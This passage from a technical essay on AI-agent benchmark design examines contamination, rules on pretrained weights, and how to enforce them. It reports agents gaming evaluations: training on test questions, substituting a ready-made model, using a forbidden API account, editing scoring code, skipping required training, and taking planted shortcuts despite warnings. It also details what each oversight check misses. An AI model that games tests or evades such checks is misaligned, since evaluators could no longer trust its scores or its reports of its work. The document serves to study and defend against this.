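Private test data solves that problem as long as it stays private. Ten of *ML2B*'s 35 competitions are private, so its designers can compare an agent's scores on public and private tasks. If one agent does much worse on the private tasks and another doesn't, memory is a plausible reason. Outsiders, however, can't check private data for errors, as users of MLE-bench have done with its data. Test inputs can also leak when an agent runs on a company's servers, because the company receives whatever the agent reads from its folder. Private data also doesn't prevent agents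 from using general recipes they already know, since the usual methods of image classification still apply to a private set of photographs.

With synthetic tasks, no earlier solution exists. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, use language models to turn real competitions into new ones. One of their examples turns a task on animal photographs into one on road damage. A program draws the road images, and a hidden rule sets each label:

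l = f(z) + ε

Here z stands for the features of an image, such as the share of its pixels on edges, f is the rule that turns them into a damage level l, and ε is noise. The program also trains several simple models to check that the task can be learned and to set the score thresholds.

Zhou and colleagues built these tasks to train agents, so they kept the datasets to between 50 and 200 examples, which lets a solution run in under 15 seconds instead of about 200. Such small datasets are a serious drawback in a benchmark, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 test examples has a standard error of 4 points, and few agents would choose to train a large network on so little data. A designer could generate more data, but the agent would still be looking for a rule that a language model invented, which may be simpler than anything in real data. Synthetic tasks do exercise some of the right skills,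 since agents trained on them won 20 to 67% more medals on MLE-bench Lite than agents trained only to imitate worked examples.

Chan and colleagues suggest regularly adding new Kaggle competitions. A competition that ends after the language model's training data was collected can't be in that data. But the human leaderboard is final only when the competition closes, and winners often publish their solutions soon afterward, so each competition stays uncontaminated only until the next generation of language models. Replacing competitions also makes it hard to compare scores from different years.

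*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* also tested its agents on 40 tasks from NatureBench, a newer benchmark of scientific research problems with no public collection of solutions. Its simple agent, Malena, matched or beat the more elaborate agents, as it had on MLE-bench with strong language models. The ranking of the agents therefore probably doesn't depend on remembered Kaggle solutions. All the agents were run with the same language models, which *AgentGA* (2026) points out gives them a common source of prior exposure. Prior exposure can still bias comparisons between different language models, because one may have trained on far more Kaggle material than another.

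Designers who can't replace their tasks can remove the ones that a language model seems to have memorized. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic does this for SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software bugs from which *Singularity-Bench* takes 100 of its test problems. It also reports that OpenAI has stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination.

*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark on designing algorithms for large optimization problems, had only 74 of its 180 tasks left after such a filter removed every task that at least one model seemed to remember. The models' scores changed by at most about eight percentage points. For Claude Fable 5, removing only the tasks flagged for that model lowered the share of workable solutions from 0.69 to 0.67. Memorization seems to have had little effect on these scores, but the designers had to check every model to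 establish that, and they would have to repeat the check for each new one.

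## Writing and enforcing the rule on weights

An agent that breaks a rule on pretrained weights usually submits a good model. If it submits a model that a company spent months training, that model does as well on hidden test questions as on visible ones, so the score doesn't reveal the violation. A benchmark designer therefore needs a rule that an agent can follow and a checker can apply, and a way to find out where the submitted weights came from.

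### What counts as outside weights

In *Rules clarification*, a forum thread on the contest site DrivenData, a contestant noted that external data seemed to be off limits and asked whether checkpoints counted as external data. The contestant also asked about checkpoints that a team had trained elsewhere on similar data. The organizers allowed pretrained computer-vision models "provided they were available freely and openly in that form at the start". The phrase "in that form" excludes a checkpoint that a team has trained further in private, because the new version was never openly available.

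The contestant had a point, since a checkpoint passes on what it learned from outside data. The same goes for several things that an agent may not think of as checkpoints:

- Some software libraries install trained weights along with their code. A rule that only bans downloads doesn't cover weights that are already on the disk.
- Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Someone else's network learned them from a large body of text, and an agent that loads them gets that network's first layer.
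- A tokenizer also comes from outside text, since its developers choose word fragments by how often they occur, but it holds far less knowledge than embeddings do. The from-scratch task in *Singularity-Bench* supplies the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, although it supplies no pretrained weights.
- Even scaling constants can come from outside. In 1GC-7RC's photograph task, the pictures' color values are scaled with statistics from ImageNet.
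- Another model's answers can pass on some of its skill without any of its weights. The agent can also write training examples itself, as Opus 4.5 did when it trained Gemma-3-4B to give health advice.

The rule can cover most of these cases by defining a pretrained weight as any number fitted to data outside the task, unless it is listed as an exception. This definition bans embeddings and bundled weights, and the designer must list the tokenizer and the color statistics as exceptions to allow them.

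The rule needs a separate sentence about training on text from other models. The mid-training task in *Singularity-Bench* handles this well by limiting training to the supplied data collection and the trained model's own output. This excludes text from every other model, including the agent, without naming them.

### The wording in three benchmarks

| | 1GC-7RC | PostTrainBench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
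| Permitted starting weights | None on six tasks, two supplied networks on the seventh | The supplied base model | Not stated |
| Running other models | Not stated, but no downloads | Permitted by the judge's instructions | No outside language-model service for writing code or predictions |
| Training on other models' text | Not stated | Not through the supplied OpenAI account, otherwise not stated | Not stated |
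| Internet | No | Yes | Up to the developer |
| Penalty | Disqualification of the run | The untouched model's score | Disqualification for copied code |

Kampa and colleagues have the clearest rule on weights. It begins "No pretrained weights: models are trained from scratch" and applies no matter how the agent gets the weights. Separate rules ban downloads and new software. None of these rules mentions text that the agent writes, so an agent could add its own imitation of Shakespeare to the training data without clearly breaking a rule.

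PostTrainBench gives slightly different rules to the agent and to the language model that judges its work. Rank and colleagues tell the agent that it may not fine-tune any other model and that it is "forbidden to download an instruction tuned version" of the supplied one. The judge's instructions permit downloading other models to look at or run, but forbid "investigating the internals" of one. An agent that downloads the instruction-tuned version for comparison therefore breaks its own instructions but passes the judge, while an agent that studies the weights of an unrelated model follows its instructions but fails the judge.

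The rule on test data has a similar gap. Agents may read the test questions and run the scoring script, but may not train on the questions. Rank and colleagues also count it as contamination when an agent studies which questions its model got wrong and writes new training examples to target those weaknesses. A reader could reasonably interpret the rules as allowing or forbidding this. The issue wouldn't come up if agents had separate practice questions and never saw the real ones.

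MLE-bench has no written rule on weights, but Chan and colleagues tell the agent to solve the task "by training a model" and not to label the test data by hand. Read literally, the instruction allows the agent to use a ready-made classifier only after fine-tuning it, even if only for a minute.

### What agents did in PostTrainBench

Rank and colleagues had the judge audit the code, training scripts and data of a group of newly tested agents. It raised 23 contamination flags across five of them. The flags fall into four kinds:

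- training directly on the test questions, which was the most common
- writing test questions into supposedly new training data
- building training data around the test's contents or the model's errors on it
- using a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test

Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags in 84 runs, eight of them on the Python test. MiniMax M2.5's flags were on the science and function-calling tests. GPT-5.3 Codex had one substantive flag, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had none.

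Opus 4.6 also had the highest score, and Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking. The counts support this only weakly. Opus 4.6 ran each pair of model and test three times, and 12 of its 84 runs (14%) were flagged. Kimi K2.5 ran each pair once and broke rules on four different tests, so at least four of its 28 runs (also 14%) were violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

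In the one case of model substitution, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to fine-tune the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, then submitted the official instruction-following version. A comment in its script gave the failures as the reason. In an early trial with simpler instructions, a Claude agent had also downloaded an instruction-tuned model instead of training the supplied one, and another agent had altered the scoring code. Rank and colleagues responded by tightening the instructions and adding the judge.

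Agents can also break a rule late in a long session. The harness gives agents access to an OpenAI account because some tests need a language model to grade the answers, and the instructions forbid any other use. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this ban. More than four hours and several failed training attempts later, it used the account to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the ban was no longer in the text the agent could see. If the harness did the grading itself, agents would not need access to the account.

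Some violations may be mistakes. For example, the function-calling test stores its questions in a file section called "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used that section for training. The score is invalid whether or not the agent meant to break the rule, so the rule should depend only on what the agent did.

Agents also followed the rules when breaking them would have been easy. One Claude agent noticed that the official Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling, then reread its instructions and went back to the base model.

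### Skipped training in RE-Bench

RE-Bench is METR's set of research-engineering tasks. In one, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model and must make the script run faster while producing almost the same weights as the original. METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 skipped the intended work in nearly every attempt. METR also tried rewording the instructions, which helped only in narrow settings.

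o3 is an old model now, but the task's weakness doesn't depend on the model. The harness measures the running time and compares the final weights with a reference. Neither measurement shows whether any training took place, so a designer who sets such a task also has to check the process.

### BaitBench's optional shortcuts

The PostTrainBench flags don't show how often agents take a shortcut when one is available, because nobody knows how many shortcuts each agent noticed. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in each task of *BaitBench*. They gave seven agents small tables of made-up data and asked for the best possible score on a public test set. The shortcut raises that score but doesn't work on a second, hidden test set.

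In the first task, every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent has to predict

y = β·x + b_e + noise

Here x is the row's 50 features, β is the weights that link them to the answer, and b_e is an offset specific to entity e. The features contain no information about the offset. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a model can learn each one's offset, but the hidden test has new entities. In the second task, public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent can't expect to beat 50%.

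The agents ran every task under two sets of instructions. Under the first, they only had to get a good score without directly using the public test labels. The second added a validity rule that warned against shortcuts such as exploiting duplicates and overlapping entities. Two language models then judged whether each submission relied on a shortcut.

| Agent | Without the validity rule | With the validity rule |
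|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All agents | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Across both conditions, the rate was 57.1%. Kimi K2.5's rate was low partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among its runs that recorded experiments, the rate was 46.8%. Rates varied even more by task than by agent, at 82.5% for overlapping entities, 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% for coin flips.

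The first column is open to dispute, because an agent told to get the lowest error on a public test can fairly treat a repeated user as useful information, as a Kaggle contestant would. The shortcuts in the second column are harder to excuse, because agents used them in more than half of the runs even though the instructions specifically warned against them. Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges flagged.

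BaitBench has no pretrained weights, so its rates can't be used to predict how often agents will break a weights rule. They are better evidence of how far a designer can rely on instructions.

### What each defense catches

| Defense | Prevents or catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Violations by agents that would have misunderstood the task | Agents that ignore or lose track of them |
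| No network | Downloads of models, test data and solutions | Weights already on the disk, and whatever the agent's language model remembers |
| Approved list of weights | Disputes over what the agent may use | Unlisted weights, unless the harness checks for them |
| Locked evaluator outside the workspace | Changes to the scoring code | Ready-made models and training on test data |
| Log audit | Commands and downloads on record | Anything the logs leave out |
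| Language-model judge | Suspicious code in more runs than people could read | Violations it has no question about |
| Untouched model's score for violators | Gains from violations that a checker has found | Undetected violations |

Instructions take almost no effort to add, and specific ones seem to work better than general ones. In a small trial, Prasad and colleagues removed PostTrainBench's explicit prohibitions, and agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of four under the original rules. The trial is only suggestive because it had nine runs with varying models and time limits, but the difference is much larger than the six points that BaitBench's validity rule achieved.

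Another small trial suggested that asking agents to log their experiments stops cheating. On PostTrainBench's school math test, cheating fell from two of three runs to none. But BaitBench's agents had the same logging instruction throughout and still took shortcuts. Asking them to assess each experiment's validity as they logged it barely changed the shortcut rate, which was 55.6% without the assessment and 56.3% with it.

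### Closing the network and locking the evaluator

Telling an agent not to use the internet is a weaker safeguard than blocking its access. Kampa and colleagues put the ban in the agent's instructions and check for violations afterward, while *Singularity-Bench* cuts off the agent's workspace from the internet. The language model inside the agent usually runs on a company's servers, so the harness has to keep the connection to those servers open and block all others.

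Closing the network would have prevented the substitution by Kimi K2.5, if the official model wasn't already on the machine. It would also have removed much of what PostTrainBench tests, because its agents have to find their own training data, which a practitioner would do online. A designer can supply a large data collection instead, as *Singularity-Bench* does with 1.1 terabytes, but the agent can then choose only from what the designer thought to include. A free-choice task would lose even more, because finding a checkpoint is part of the skill it tests. Providing a local copy of a model library keeps some of that search in the task.

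A list of approved weights works best when the harness supplies them. In 1GC-7RC's segmentation task, both permitted networks are in the agent's folder before the run begins, so the agent has no reason to download anything, and any other pretrained file is suspicious.

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how much a locked evaluator achieves on three small training tasks. They tested two protections: computing the score with a clean copy of the scoring code, and stopping training code from reading the test files. When a scripted attacker attempted both kinds of violation, each protection alone stopped one kind every time and never stopped the other, while the two together stopped both.

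They also ran agents without telling them to cheat. The agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never tried to read the test files during training. The agents used small language models and had only two designs, so one design that always edits the scoring code could account for the whole 50%. The finding about the protections is more reliable than this rate. Locking the evaluator made a typical run 25 to 31% longer, though full protection added only about 2% when the agent changed nothing.

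A locked evaluator cannot enforce a rule on weights, because it scores any model that loads, wherever its weights came from. It would have given the official Qwen3-1.7B a high and accurate score. Hidden test data has the same limit, because a ready-made model would show no gap between public and hidden accuracy. In BaitBench, hidden data clearly exposes other shortcuts, with a median gap of 25 percentage points in flagged runs and half a point in the others.

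The harness can also have weaknesses. *Singularity-Bench* reports that security tests found several in Harbor, an existing framework for running agents, and that an extended version of Harbor blocked every attack its developers tried.

### Audits, judges and false alarms

Kampa and colleagues audit the agent's printed output, snapshots of its files and the record of its tool calls. This audit can reveal a download that left no trace in the final code, but it takes time, and someone has to decide what to look for in 245 runs.

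Chan and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to check whether the agent behind each medal-winning submission wrote the predictions by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to reach unauthorized resources. It did not check where the weights came from. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as handwritten, but people reviewed the flags and found that every one was a false alarm. Automatic disqualification would have cut o1-preview's medal rate from 16.9% to about 14.5%. It would have barely changed the medal rate of GPT-4o, running in the same program, because the tool flagged only 0.6% of its medal-winning submissions.

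The check for copied code compared submissions with up to 50 public notebooks per competition, and no submission exceeded the 60% similarity that would have triggered a human review.

Newer judges are more reliable, at least on clear cases. BaitBench's two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and a third judge from an unrelated company flagged a similar share of runs overall, 59.5%. Agreement was weakest on the coin-flip task, where one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. BaitBench's judges can also see the hidden scores, which makes their work much easier, while PostTrainBench's judge doesn't have that help.

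A judge may also be more lenient toward agents built on its own model family. PostTrainBench uses GPT-5.1 Codex to judge every agent, including OpenAI's. Prasad and colleagues tested their Claude and GPT judges for this leniency and found no significant effect.

The scope of the questions is a more serious limit. PostTrainBench's judge checks only whether the agent trained on test data and whether it used a forbidden model. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro got around a fixed setting of the scoring script and mentioned this in its final message. Neither question covers this. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may flag clean runs and miss violations, so a person should confirm each flag before it changes a score and read a sample of the runs that passed.

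### Tracing the submitted weights

In a fixed-checkpoint task, the harness can compare the submitted weights with published ones. An exact match with an official model is enough to decide the case without a judge. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a submission that is numerically closer to another public model than to the supplied one also warrants review.

A stronger check is to rerun the agent's final training script from the permitted starting weights on a machine with no other models. *Rules clarification* similarly required all results to be reproducible. Training varies from run to run, so the designer should compare scores rather than exact weights. The check at most doubles the compute used for training, and the designer can limit it to the leading entries. It detects model substitution but not training on test questions, because a script that trains on them will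 reproduce its score.

Liu and colleagues reduce the need for checks by having the agent choose datasets and settings while a fixed program does the training. That program keeps the evaluation data out of the training data, so the agent doesn't have to remember the rule. But the program can exclude only the overlap it detects, and a dataset with reworded test questions might still get through. The score also doesn't reflect the agent's ability to write training code, which is much of what PostTrainBench measures.

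### What a violation should cost

PostTrainBench gives violators the untouched model's score. This removes the gain from a violation but adds little further penalty. Suppose that honest training would score h, a ready-made model c and the untouched model b, and that the judge catches a share p of substitutions. Substitution then gives a higher average score than honest training whenever

p < (c − h) / (c − b)

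On function calling, the best agent's models average 75.9, the official models 85.0 and the untouched models 1.5, so honest training has a higher expected score than substituting an official model if the judge catches more than 11% of substitutions. On creative writing, the averages are 7.8, 70.2 and 1.3, and the judge has to catch more than 91%. The penalty therefore deters substitution least on the tests where agents have made the least honest progress. Scoring violators at zero, instead of giving them the untouched model's score, would lower the 91% only to 89%, because the untouched models already score close to zero.

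The penalty can raise the score of an agent whose training has failed completely. Kimi K2.5's own models produced garbage, so the untouched model's score may have been higher than that of anything it could honestly have submitted.

Disqualifying an agent's whole entry would deter violations more strongly, but one false alarm would then erase weeks of results. A reasonable compromise is to keep PostTrainBench's penalty for confirmed violations and publish the violation rate next to the score. Readers can then distinguish an agent that trains badly from one that trains well but breaks rules, which they can't do from the penalized average alone.

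### What to disclose

Chan and colleagues ask developers to report the language model, the agent program, internet access, hardware, running time and any solutions included in the agent's instructions. Starting weights are not on their list. A benchmark report should also include:

- the full text of the weights rule as the agent received it, with all exceptions
- the name, version and release date of every checkpoint behind each scored model, including embeddings and weights bundled with libraries
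- any other model whose output went into the training data, including the agent's own language model
- whether the harness blocked the network or the instructions only banned its use, and which connections stayed open
- which checks covered which runs, how many flags they raised and how many a person confirmed
- the penalty for violations, with scores before and after it
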